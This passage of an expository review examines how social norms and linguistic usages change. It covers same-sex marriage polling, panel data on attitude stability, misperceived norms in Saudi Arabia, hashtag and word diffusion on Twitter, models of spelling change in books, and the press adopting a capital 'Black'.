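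It is harder to say why people changed their minds. Rosenfeld points to Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in the 1992 presidential campaign, which would be a shock from above, and to the growing number of Americans who knew that a friend or relative was gay. The second could involve a cascade if gay people found it easier to come out once others had. Acceptance among everyone else could then have risen quite smoothly as more of them learned that someone they knew was gay.

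Law probably contributed but did not produce a visible jump. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to recognise same-sex marriage nationwide followed 12 years of court rulings and state laws that had already legalised it in most states. Support had passed 50% by 2014, and it rose about as fast in the four years around the decision as in the four years before. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite evidence that opinion became more favourable in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, and a study in which the national decision hardened anti-gay feeling among some residents of states that had not.

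Recent US polling on same-sex marriage fits a single national tipping point poorly. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then slipped to 65% in May 2026. With a margin of error of four points, the fall in the total is only just larger than chance could explain. But while support among Democrats stayed at 87%, support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, even though a majority of the country had supported same-sex marriage for about a decade.

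Each party may instead have its own norm. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes, and Republicans who want to differ from Democrats might now have a reason to reject a view they once held. That would resemble the partisan coordination experiment by Ehret and colleagues and the identity model of Efferson, Vogt and Fehr. An opinion poll can't show whether people changed their views or only what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

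### How often do adults change their minds?

Separate surveys of different people can show how a population changes, but identifying which individuals changed requires interviewing the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which people answered the same questions three times over four years.

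Their method separates lasting changes from temporary ones. If people update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people have settled views and merely waver or misreport them, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Writing *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>3</sub> for the three answers, they estimated

expected *y*<sub>3</sub> = α + φβ*y*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − φ)β*y*<sub>1</sub>.

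Here β measures how predictable the third answer is, and φ is the weight on the second answer. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and values closer to 1 indicate more lasting change.

One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of these changes were real, about half of the 257 should have kept the new answer at the third interview. In fact 147 kept it, about 18 more than expected, or less than 1% of everyone interviewed.

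Yet the φ for this question, 0.62, was in the top quarter of all the measures. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures. On most of the others, fewer than 1% of people seemed to change for good, and the share was never more than 5%. Views on gender, race and abortion were often settled by age 18. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, however. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people reconsidered because the issue received intense public attention and political leaders changed their positions.

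These results make it unlikely that many of the attitudes in the survey were tipping between 2006 and 2014. A cascade in progress should have been visible, because some people would have switched by the second interview and not switched back, while others had yet to switch. However, the method can't detect a shock that moves everyone equally in one direction, because such a change doesn't affect φ. Misreported answers also make views look more settled than they are. Even if only 1% of people changed for good every two years, up to 10% could do so in twenty. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites longer panels, in which researchers have found that attitudes and values do change after major life transitions.

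### When people are wrong about their neighbours

Norms can also change quickly when people hide their preferences, because people may only need to learn what others already think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in their session agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

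The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. At the end, each man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among uninformed men, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of informed men. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, 16% of informed men and 6% of uninformed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, while 6% and 1% said their wives had interviewed for one. The study was too small to show whether more wives were working.

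In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Telling the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%.

Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, these experiments are good evidence that mistaken beliefs about others were holding people back. They are weaker evidence of tipping. The researchers corrected beliefs directly and did not measure whether the informed men influenced anyone else, and about two thirds of those men still took the gift card. The misperception may also have lasted for years, since a survey in 2010 and 2011 had already found 77% of Saudi men in favour. Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who often discussed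 the subject with friends and relatives had fairly accurate beliefs, but that many men rarely discussed it.

People can also agree with a general statement but disagree about what it means in practice. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's employment, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family.

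### Which norms tip?

Tipping models fit best when people lose something each time they fail to match others and care more about matching than about which option wins. Driving on one side of the road is the clearest case. With moral norms, people often care at least as much about which option wins, as seems true of female genital cutting in Gezira, and behavior can then stay mixed for a long time. Some moral norms may change through intermediate steps. La Ferrara (2025) models cutting in Somalia this way, with people adopting a milder form when the social penalty for moving directly from one norm to another is too high. Each step could be abrupt locally while the national average changes gradually.

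Norms that depend on mistaken beliefs about others can change within months once people learn the truth, but they can also last for years if nobody talks about the subject. Private convictions formed early in life mostly change as generations replace one another, unless an issue becomes prominent enough to make adults reconsider. American support for legalising marijuana rose considerably in the same period as support for same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, while the change on marijuana came mainly from cohort replacement. The national trends alone do not show this difference.

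## Do new words and usages spread online through repeated exposure?

A social media archive records the time of every public post and often who was talking to whom, so researchers can count how many of a user's contacts had used a new word before the user first did. Surveys that return to the same people every two years can miss most of what happens in between. Most of this work concerns Twitter (now X), where messages were public and easy to collect.

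### Counting contacts before first use

Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, studied hashtags, the labels beginning with # that users add to messages to mark a subject. Let *E*(*k*) be the number of users who at some point had exactly *k* contacts who had used a hashtag, but had not used it themselves. Let *I*(*k*) be the number of those who went on to use it before another contact did. The chance of adoption at *k* contacts is then

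*p*(*k*) = *I*(*k*)/*E*(*k*).

If 10,000 users had two adopting contacts and 200 of them adopted before a third contact did, *p*(2) is 2%. A graph of *p*(*k*) against *k* is called an exposure curve. In simple contagion the curve is flat, because each new contact adds the same independent chance. With a strict threshold of three, *p*(*k*) is zero at one and two contacts and 100% at three. A rising curve is therefore a sign of reinforcement.

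Romero and colleagues collected over three billion messages from more than 60 million users between August 2009 and January 2010. They counted someone as a user's contact if the user had addressed that person by name in at least three messages. For the 500 hashtags with the most users, the average chance of adopting a hashtag peaked at roughly 2% after two to four contacts had used it, then fell. The users most open to a hashtag adopt it early, so those who still haven't adopted it after seeing five contacts use it are mostly people who never will. The fall therefore doesn't mean that further contacts put people off.

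The shape of the curve varied with the topic. Romero and colleagues called the height of the peak "stickiness", and measured "persistence" as the area under the curve divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses it. Persistence was unusually high for political hashtags and unusually low for what they called idioms, such as #cantlivewithout, which users mostly adopted after a few exposures or not at all. Romero and colleagues took the political result as the first large-scale confirmation of Centola and Macy's theory, reasoning that using a political hashtag can alienate some of a user's friends.

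Persistence is an awkward measure of complex contagion because simple contagion produces a perfectly flat curve, which has the highest possible persistence. The political curve is better evidence. It was within the range expected for a random set of hashtags at low exposure counts and rose above that range at higher counts. But sports hashtags were also unusually persistent, and most people don't consider it controversial to name a team.

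The first 500 users of each political hashtag were also more closely connected. On average, they had 2.55 ties to one another, compared with 1.41 for all hashtags, and formed 935 triangles of mutual contacts, compared with 384. Complex contagion is supposed to need this kind of clustering, but we would also expect to see it if people who care about politics talk to each other anyway.

### Similar friends and shared events

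An exposure curve can rise even if nobody influences anyone else. Suppose that football fans have a 5% chance of using a hashtag in a given period and everyone else has a 1% chance, whatever their contacts do. Fans mostly know other fans, so users with more adopting contacts are more likely to be fans. If 10% of users with one adopting contact are fans, 1.4% of that group adopt the hashtag. If 60% of users with three adopting contacts are fans, 3.4% adopt it. The adoption rate more than doubles because of homophily alone. Romero and colleagues therefore use their curves to predict adoption and warn that the curves may not show what causes it.

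In *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* (2008), Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian proposed the shuffle test to check whether friends influence each other's behaviour. They distinguish influence from homophily and from the environment, meaning outside causes that affect friends together. For example, two friends in the same city may post photographs of the same landmark with the same label without either copying the other. If friends adopt a label only because they are alike, the date one adopts it should be unrelated to the date the other does. Researchers therefore keep the network and the list of adopters the same, randomly reassign the adoption dates among the adopters, and measure the link between friends' behaviour again. If the link is about as strong as before, influence is not needed to explain it.

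In a small example, one pair of friends adopts a new word on days 1 and 2, and another pair adopts it on days 9 and 10. Each second friend adopts after one day of exposure, so there are two adoptions in two days of exposure, a daily chance of 100%. If the shuffle gives one pair days 1 and 9 and the other days 2 and 10, each second friend is exposed for eight days before adopting. There are then two adoptions in 16 days, and the daily chance falls to 12.5%, a drop that points to influence.

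Anagnostopoulos and colleagues tried the test on Flickr, a photo-sharing site where users label their pictures with tags. Friends' tags were clearly correlated, which could have been mistaken for contagion, but shuffling the dates made little difference, so the correlation gave no evidence of influence.

The shuffle test assumes that all adopters draw their dates from the same distribution. If teenagers pick up a word in spring and their parents in autumn, and each group mostly talks among itself, friends will adopt close together in time without influencing each other. Shuffling destroys that pattern, so the test wrongly indicates influence. A local radio programme that reaches a circle of friends in the same week would have the same effect. *Ruling out latent homophily in social networks* cites a more general proof by Shalizi and Thomas that homophily based on unobserved traits can't be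 distinguished from influence. The shuffle test avoids this problem only by making assumptions about timing.

### Sixteen words on Twitter

Goel, Soni and colleagues (2016), in *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks*, applied the shuffle test to new words. They started with every public message that several million Twitter users posted between June 2013 and June 2014, then kept only those written in English from within the United States, excluding retweets. They counted two users as contacts if each had replied to the other, which excluded fans who write to celebrities and get no answer.

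They chose 16 words typical of eight American cities, in three classes:

| Class | Examples | Effect of more adopting contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Words from speech | "hella" (very), "jawn" (a thing of any kind), "cookout" | None beyond the first |
| Phonetic spellings | "ard" (all right), "inna" (in a), "yeen" (you ain't) | Adoption rises |
| Abbreviations | "tfti" (thanks for the information), "lls" (laughing, with an expletive) | Adoption rises |

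For each word, Goel and colleagues calculated the share of users who adopted it after one, two, and three or more contacts had used it, and divided each share by the corresponding share in the shuffled data. After one contact, the ratio was above one and almost the same for all three classes of words, which suggests that influence had some effect on the adoption of each. The ratio rose with more contacts for phonetic spellings and abbreviations but stayed level for words from speech.

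Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to social risk. Someone who writes "ard" may seem unable to spell, or seem to be imitating a group they don't belong to, so it helps to see several friends write it first. Words like "hella" carry less risk because they are already familiar from conversation. This matches Centola and Macy's argument about legitimacy, and is probably the best evidence available from ordinary writing for phonetic spellings and abbreviations.

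The flat result for words from speech is harder to interpret. If people mostly hear "jawn" in conversation, the number of their Twitter contacts who have written it is a poor measure of their exposure, and the curve could look flat even if reinforcement mattered. This class also includes "cookout" and "graffiti", which every fluent speaker knows, so a user who writes "cookout" for the first time that year probably already knew the word and had a new reason to use it, such as an invitation.

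### Whose use of a word matters?

Exposure alone can't determine how people write. Goel and colleagues point out that many African American speakers keep a distinct dialect although they constantly hear other varieties of English. Sociolinguists often explain this by identity, since speech shows which group a person belongs to. A non-standard form can also have what they call covert prestige, which means that people approve of it locally even though outsiders look down on it. If a local norm supports a form in this way, local contacts should influence its use more than distant ones do.

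To compare kinds of contact, Goel and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The rate at which a user writes a word at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α e<sup>−(*t* − *t*<sub>*n*</sub>)</sup>,

where μ is the user's ordinary rate, *t*<sub>*n*</sub> is the time in hours of each earlier use by the user or a contact, and α is the influence of whoever wrote it. They then tested whether the model fitted better if α could be larger for some contacts than for others.

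In one test, Goel and colleagues examined whether embedded ties, which join people with many contacts in common, have a different influence from other ties. They scored each tie by adding up 1/log(*d*) over the shared contacts, where *d* is the shared contact's own number of contacts. A shared friend with ten contacts counts for more than twice as much as one with 200. Modeling the influence of the top-scoring tenth of ties separately improved the fit for seven of the 16 words. Doing the same for contacts in the same city improved it for only three, so there is little support for covert prestige. The less common words, with fewer than about 10,000 uses, provided too little data to show a difference either way.

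Embedded ties mattered for "hella", "jawn" and "cookout" as well as for spellings and abbreviations. They may therefore carry more influence partly because people care more about close friends' opinions, and not only because they provide reinforcement from several people. The model also captures only quick responses, because it assumes that influence falls by almost two thirds in an hour and is nearly gone within a day. Someone who reads a word on Monday and first uses it on Friday counts as uninfluenced. The model is therefore better at detecting friends repeating each other's words in conversation than slow changes of habit.

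### Hashtags spread by bots

Researchers have more control if they introduce the new usage themselves. For *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues used 39 bots, automated Twitter accounts that posed as people living around San Francisco. The bots attracted about 25,000 followers. Whenever someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too, so many people followed several. In November and early December 2014, the bots promoted eight hashtags new to Twitter, such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, and the researchers recorded which followers retweeted messages containing them.

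Mønsted and colleagues compared two models, both of which assume that a follower sees any given message with probability *q*. In their simple model, every message a follower sees has the same chance ρ of leading to a retweet. After *N* messages the total chance is

1 − (1 − ρ*q*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

whether the messages came from one bot or from several. In their complex model, only the number of different bots matters, and the chance of a retweet follows an S-shaped curve that rises fastest near a threshold. The complex model fitted better for every value of *q*, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a few messages and too many after a large number, as one would expect if repeats from the same bot added little.

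This is good evidence that different sources count for more than repetition. It is weaker evidence of a threshold, because the two models differ both in what they count and in the shape of the curve. Mønsted and colleagues did not fit a model in which each new bot adds an independent chance of adoption, which is what simple contagion means in most of the work described so far, and such a model might have done nearly as well. Followers also chose how many bots to follow, and people who readily follow strangers may readily retweet them. Finally, a retweet takes one click and repeats someone else's words, so it is a smaller step than starting to use a new word.

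### Pronouns in profiles

Pronoun lists such as "she/her" or "they/them" reflect people's values more than hashtags and abbreviations do, because many people who add one to their profile want to tell others how to refer to them and also to show support for transgender and nonbinary people. Tucker and Jones (2023), in *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence*, tracked these lists in the bios (short self-descriptions) of active US Twitter accounts from early 2015 to June 2022. Their data covered between 5 and 11 million accounts each year.

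Use of all five pronoun lists studied grew many times over, and by the first half of 2022, 4.6% of accounts had one in their bio. "She/her" was the most common, appearing in 224 of every 10,000 bios, followed by "he/him" in 158 and "they/them" in 37. Growth seemed to stop in 2021, and use may have fallen slightly since. The counts alone can't show whether the practice had stalled for good or was in a slow period before a jump.

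Tucker and Jones also sampled about 3,000 users with pronouns in their bios and 3,000 without. Those with pronouns were more likely than average to follow, and be followed by, other people with pronouns, while those without had unusually few such ties. Tucker and Jones offer three explanations: people may prefer to follow others who list pronouns, follow people who resemble them in other ways, or copy the people they follow. Their data show that people who list pronouns do resemble one another in other ways. Bios with pronouns were 2.4 times as likely as the average bio to contain the word "student". Terms from left-wing politics were also much more common in them, while terms from religion, sport, finance and right-wing politics were rarer.

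Outside encouragement also matters here, because universities and companies were urging people to share their pronouns. In 2021, LinkedIn, Instagram and Zoom each added a pronoun field. Twitter had no such field, so its bios are useful for comparing years, but its users could still have picked up the habit elsewhere.

To tell whether users copy pronouns from people in their network or merely resemble them, researchers need to know when each user added pronouns. *What are Your Pronouns?* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used more than two billion tweets collected over two years to study how users' exposure to pronouns in their network related to whether they later added their own. According to Tucker and Jones, the researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict who would add pronouns next, using the dates on which users had added them and records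 of who had retweeted or mentioned whom. Users who had interacted with people listing nonbinary pronouns were more likely to add pronouns later. Contact with "she/her" users was linked to adding "she/her", and the same pattern held for "he/him" and nonbinary pronouns.

The order of events fits influence, so this is stronger evidence than clustering alone. However, the selective pattern partly counts against influence. Seeing "she/her" in a friend's bio might persuade a man to list his pronouns, but he would list "he/him", so if the habit of listing pronouns were spreading, it should pass between women and men fairly easily. The matching pronouns could mean that people copy those they identify with, or only that women interact more with women and adopted at about the same time. Correctly predicting who adopts next also doesn't show whether one contact would have been enough.

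### Several simple contagions at once

All these studies follow one word or practice at a time, although users pick up many together. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, show that interactions between contagions can look like reinforcement where there is none. They start with the example of influenza, which can make people more vulnerable to bacterial pneumonia. Each infection may therefore spread faster where the other is common, even though one contact is enough to pass on either.

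In their model, adopters of a practice pass it on at rate β if they have adopted only that practice, and at a higher rate αβ if they have also adopted a second one. If *c* is the share of adopters who have both, the average rate is

β(1 + (α − 1)*c*).

Suppose α is 5. The practice spreads at 1.4β when it is rare and only 10% of its adopters also have the other one, and at 3.4β when it is common and 60% have both. Someone who tracked only the first practice would see each adopter become more persuasive as the number of adopters grew, and would probably conclude that people were waiting for reinforcement. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues prove that in a population where everyone mixes freely, a model of complex contagion can exactly reproduce the curve as long as adoption keeps moving in one direction.

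Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues also tested whether data on who is in contact with whom could distinguish these kinds of contagion. They simulated 10,000 people in overlapping circles of contacts and recorded how many of each person's contacts had adopted before that person did. This number distinguished simple contagion from both complex contagion and interacting simple contagions, but it didn't distinguish those two from each other. They conclude that measuring social reinforcement from observed spread is practically impossible, because no one can list all the ideas and habits that might be interacting.

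The objection applies well to the words Goel and colleagues studied. "Ard", "inna" and "lls" were all typical of Baltimore and its neighbours, and a user who has picked up one may find the next easier to adopt. Pronoun lists likewise spread alongside other signs of political and sexual identity. The objection has less force against Centola's health forum experiment, which used randomly assigned networks. The distinction may not matter much for forecasts, since both processes can produce sudden jumps. But a campaign would need to recruit several members of the same circle if adoption depends on repeated exposure, whereas it could promote a companion practice if adopting one practice makes another easier to adopt.

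### Can the pattern of spread reveal the mechanism?

Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, tried to tell the two kinds of contagion apart by the order in which people adopt. Well-connected people are usually among the first to catch a simple contagion, but they may adopt late if people wait for a given share of their contacts to adopt, as in Watts's model. The researchers correlated each person's place in the order of adoption with their number of contacts, added similar measures for groups of three, and trained a program to classify the spread as simple, threshold-based or driven by groups. The program was right about 84% of the time across nine networks, and more than 70% of the time on a single network when it had data on only a fifth of the people.

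Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025), in *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy*, use topology, the mathematics of shape, to tell the two kinds of contagion apart. They measure how long a practice takes to fill each loop of ties in a network. Complex contagion tends to travel through triangles of mutual friends, which fill quickly, while simple contagion can also travel around long loops. On networks not used in training, the method was right at least 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for the correlation between order of adoption and number of contacts. It worked less well for thresholds of seven or more, because hardly anyone reached them and most adoptions came from people who had acted early.

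Both studies simulated contagions on real networks recorded in workplaces, schools and email systems, so the researchers knew which rules had produced each contagion. Neither study considered interacting contagions, so their results don't address the point raised by Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues. They do show that researchers can recognise a strict enough form of complex contagion when simple contagion is the only alternative.

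Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, went further and classified real adoptions. They followed about 8,500 Twitter users interested in French politics and looked at #GiletsJaunes, the hashtag of the "yellow vest" protests that began in 2018. Each adoption could be simple, complex or spontaneous, meaning independent of the user's contacts. Two methods that had both done well on simulated data disagreed almost completely about the same 6,274 adoptions:

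| Method | Simple | Complex | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood calculation | 4,440 | 1,447 | 387 |
| Trained classifier | 970 | 349 | 4,955 |

Andres and colleagues trace the problem to waiting times. A user persuaded by one message may not post for days, and by then several more contacts may have used the hashtag. To an observer, the user seems to have adopted it after five contacts did, although one was enough. This delay affects every exposure curve and can make a simple contagion look complex.

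They then trained a new classifier on simulations that included such delays, where it was right 72% of the time. It labelled most adoptions of #GiletsJaunes as simple, fewer as complex and the fewest as spontaneous. This result is in tension with the earlier finding on political hashtags, and with work by Fink and colleagues on 20 Nigerian hashtags from 2014. According to Shamsaddini and Rahimian's summary of that work, complex contagion fitted the politically sensitive hashtags better, and simple contagion fitted most of the others. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind any of the French adoptions, so the new labels can't be checked either. They are also compatible with a large role for repetition, because a simple contagion can take many messages to succeed. Many users may have adopted #GiletsJaunes after seeing it repeatedly, without needing to see it from many different people.

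## How fast does a new norm take over in published text?

Scanned books go back centuries, compared with only a few years for social media archives. For many old spellings, historians also know whether an authority ordered the change. In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) studied 2,541 changes of spelling and wording in English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008. They took yearly word counts from Google's Ngram data and sorted the changes by who, if anyone, had directed them.

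| Who directed the change | Changes studied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A formal institution, the Royal Spanish Academy | 23 spellings | *quando* to *cuando* ("when"), 1815 |
| An informal authority, American dictionaries | 900 spellings | "centre" to "center" |
| Nobody | 1,571 Spanish verbs, the adverb *solo*, 46 American words and expressions | "rubbish" to "garbage" |

Spanish verbs have two interchangeable endings in the past subjunctive, a form used for wishes and hypothetical events. Around 1800, writers chose *-se* about 80% of the time and *-ra* about 20%. By 2000 the proportions had reversed, and linguists still can't fully explain why.

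When the academy ruled on a spelling, the old form fell out of use within a few years. This took about as long after the 1815 reform as after the 1954 reform. Amato and colleagues had 59 books for the first reform and 2,774 for the second. American spellings changed more slowly and word by word. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" in American books almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". The Spanish verbs shifted together from one ending to the other over two centuries.

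### How authors choose a form in the model

Amato and colleagues explain all three patterns with one equation. Let *n*(*t*) be the share of uses in year *t* in which authors chose the new form. Each author contributes one use per year. A share *c* of authors are committed to one form. Of the others, a share *g* follow the institution, and the rest copy a form at random from current text, so if 30% of current uses are new, they write the new form with a probability of 30%. When the committed authors favour the new form,

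*n*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)*n*(*t*) + (1 − *c*)*gE* + *c*.

The first term counts uncommitted authors who copy the new form from others, the second counts those who use it because of the institution, and the last counts the committed authors. *E* is 1 if the institution recommends the new form and ½ if it accepts both. When the committed authors favour the old form, they add nothing to the new one, and the equation becomes

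*n*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)*n*(*t*) + (1 − *c*)*gE*.

For the academy's reforms, the best fit has *g* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.006, with the committed authors favouring the old spelling. The new spellings already made up 42% of uses in the year of the ruling. Of every 1,000 authors writing the next year, 6 stick to the old spelling, about 199 obey the academy and 795 copy. About 334 of the 795 copy the new spelling, so its share rises to 53%. The share reaches 69% after three years and 91% after ten.

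The starting figure of 42% leaves some doubt about how much of the change the academy caused. Writers may have begun to switch before the ruling, in which case the academy partly endorsed a change already under way. Alternatively, printers may have complied within the year. But the sudden change at the date of each reform is hard to explain without the academy.

### From three years to three centuries

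Each year, the gap between the new form's share and its final, equilibrium level shrinks to (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*) times what it was, so the time it takes to halve is

ln 2 / −ln[(1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)] years,

or roughly 0.7/(*c* + *g*) when both shares are small. The fitted values give:

| Change | *g* | *c* | Committed authors favour | Years to halve the gap | Final share of the new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
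| Spanish academy's spellings | 0.2 | 0.006 | Old form | 3 | 97% |
| American spellings | 0.02 | 0.003 | Old form | 30 | 87% |
| *solo* to *sólo* | 0.003 | 0.02 | New form | 30 | 94% |
| Subjunctive in *-ra* | Near 0 | 0.005 | New form | About 140 | 100% |
| American words and expressions | Near 0 | 0.002 | New form | About 350 | 100% |

A formal ruling changed usage about ten times as fast as dictionaries did, and dictionaries changed it nearly five times as fast as Spanish verb usage changed without regulation. The longest times are extrapolations, since the data cover only 208 years. The equation also fits the data only roughly in places. Starting from 20%, it predicts about 71% *-ra* by 2000, but writers reached about 80%.

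Speed doesn't reveal who caused a change. *Sólo* gained ground as fast as the American spellings, but the model attributes most of its progress to committed authors and most of theirs to dictionaries. When the institution and the committed authors both favour the new form, the equation reduces to

*n*(*t* + 1) = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *n*(*t*)),

and exchanging the values of *c* and *g* makes no difference at all. We need outside evidence to tell them apart, such as the date of a ruling or a record of how individuals write. For the Spanish verbs there is some. Amato and colleagues cite research in which people who used *-ra* mostly used nothing else, while those who alternated between the endings tended to prefer *-se*.

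*Quando* still appears in Spanish books long after 1815 because publishers reprint old works and scholars quote them, as in a 1977 book on liturgical manuscripts. An author can therefore count as "committed" to the old spelling without resisting the new one, or even being alive. In the model, the 0.6% of authors committed to the old spellings keep about 3% of uses in the old form, because other authors sometimes copy them. Under the weaker influence of dictionaries, 0.3% of authors are enough to keep 13% of uses in the old form.

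The Ngram data also count every book once, regardless of how many people read it. They cover about 4% of all books ever printed, and scientific works make up a growing share of the data after 1900. Amato and colleagues found similar patterns before and after 1900, and 71% of the changes in their American data happened before it, so the scientific books probably did not distort the main results.

### A model with no tipping point

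In the equation, authors copy the new form exactly as often as they meet it. If no institution takes sides and the committed authors favour the new form, its share grows each year by

*n*(*t* + 1) − *n*(*t*) = *c*(1 − *n*(*t*)).

This is above zero for any committed minority, however small, until the new form has taken over completely. A committed 0.5% can therefore raise an ending's share from 20% towards 100% over centuries. In the naming game, a minority that small would practically never win in a large population. Andrea Baronchelli co-wrote both this study and the experiment by Centola and colleagues that put the critical mass at about 25%. Amato and colleagues acknowledge that other models contain a threshold. In their model, any writer who always uses the same form gains ground, and that would include a computer program.

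Authors may not copy in exact proportion, however. Pierrehumbert, Stonedahl and Daland (2014), in *A model of grassroots changes in linguistic systems*, compare proportional copying with a rule under which people exaggerate whatever they hear most. Someone who has met the new form in a share *m* of cases uses it with probability

*m*e<sup>*m*/τ</sup> / [*m*e<sup>*m*/τ</sup> + (1 − *m*)e<sup>(1 − *m*)/τ</sup>].

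When τ is very large, this is *m*. When τ is 0.5, people who have met the new form 30% of the time use it only 16% of the time, and those who have met it 70% of the time use it 84% of the time. This creates a tipping point at 50%. If we put this rule into the equation of Amato and colleagues, with no institution involved, a committed minority must make up about 16.5% of authors to overturn the old form. A change that always succeeds without this modest tendency to favour the majority therefore usually fails with it.

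Pierrehumbert and colleagues simulated networks of 256 people in which one person starts to use a new expression. When people exaggerated, using the more common form even more often than they heard it, and nobody had a preference for or against novelty, the expression always died out. When people copied in proportion to what they heard, it occasionally spread by luck. It did much better when some people liked novelty, others disliked it equally, and those who liked it were close to the innovator. In those networks, a moderate tendency to exaggerate helped most, and innovators with a small or medium number of contacts were most likely to succeed. Ordinary speakers start most changes in language, so this is a more plausible explanation of how those changes spread than influence from a few famous people.

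### What an S-curve can and cannot show

With constant *c* and *g*, the new form gains most in the first year and less in every year after that, so the equation doesn't produce an S-curve. The curve for a word like *cuando* looks S-shaped because the new spelling's share barely changes until the academy issues its ruling, then rises steeply and levels off. In their simulations of American spelling, Amato and colleagues had to switch on the influence of dictionaries at a different, randomly chosen time for each word.

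Independent decisions can also produce a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose 100 publishers each switch completely to a new spelling in a single day, independently of one another, and their dates follow a bell curve centred on 1900 with a standard deviation of ten years. The new spelling appears in 2% of their books in 1880, 16% in 1890, 50% in 1900, 84% in 1910 and 98% in 1920. A researcher who had only these totals might well conclude, wrongly, that the spelling had reached a tipping point in the 1890s.

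The book data contain little of the evidence that would separate these explanations. If there is a tipping point, new forms that fall short of it should decline again, while under proportional copying a new form with committed supporters should keep growing. Amato and colleagues chose only changes documented in historical records, so their data contain few failures. Their verb data do provide some evidence against a tipping point, because the share of *-ra* rose gradually across the whole range of verbs, without most of them jumping from one extreme to the other.

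In medical journals, the new norm of dropping the possessive from disease names took over for some disorders but not others. *Whose name is it anyway?* tracks the possessive, as in "Down's syndrome", in the names of six disorders across the titles of 82,249 papers. Nearly all authors used it until the early 1970s. For Down syndrome and Gaucher disease, its use then fell at an almost constant rate of about two percentage points a year, to 15% of titles or less. For Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, the decline began at about the same time but stopped around 1980, and the possessive has stayed above 80% since.

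Either a missed tipping point or proportional copying could explain the stalled cases. If some authors always use the old form, some always use the new one, and everyone else copies each form in proportion to its current use, the new form's share of usage settles at its share among the committed authors. For example, if one author were committed to "Alzheimer disease" for every four committed to "Alzheimer's disease", the new form would stay at 20% indefinitely. The steady decline for Down syndrome fits neither account well, because change should speed up after a tipping point and gradually slow down under proportional copying.

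### A capital letter for "Black"

In 2020 many American news organisations began to capitalise "Black" when it refers to people. An earlier campaign to capitalise "Negro" succeeded much more slowly. The lawyer and editor Ferdinand Lee Barnett objected to the lower-case "n" in 1878, but the *New York Times* did not adopt the capital until 1930 (Armstrong, 2020).

The magazines *Essence* and *Ebony* had capitalised "Black" for years before the mainstream press did. The *Seattle Times* and the *Boston Globe* followed in late 2019, according to PBS (2020). On 1 June 2020, a week after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, AP wrote on Twitter that it still used lower case. Brookings' *A public letter to the Associated Press* (2020) quotes that post and asks AP to reconsider. PBS switched on 9 June, and the *Los Angeles Times*, *USA Today* and NBC News did so soon afterwards. Associated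 Press reporters wrote that AP and the *New York Times* were still studying the idea at that point. AP changed its style on 19 June, 18 days after its Twitter post, though it said the decision followed more than two years of discussion.

Editors' explanations give unusually direct evidence that they watch each other. The blogger Althouse (2020) quotes a *New York Times* editor as saying that agreement on the capital letter was growing and that the paper "should not be a holdout". A colleague added that the paper generally wants its stylebook to reflect common usage. When Minnesota's public radio network switched in August, MPR News' *Editor's note* (2020) listed AP, the *New York Times* and the *Star Tribune* among those it was joining. The Columbia Journalism Review said it checks the general rule and then looks for evidence of use, in this case from writers of colour and alternative style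 guides.

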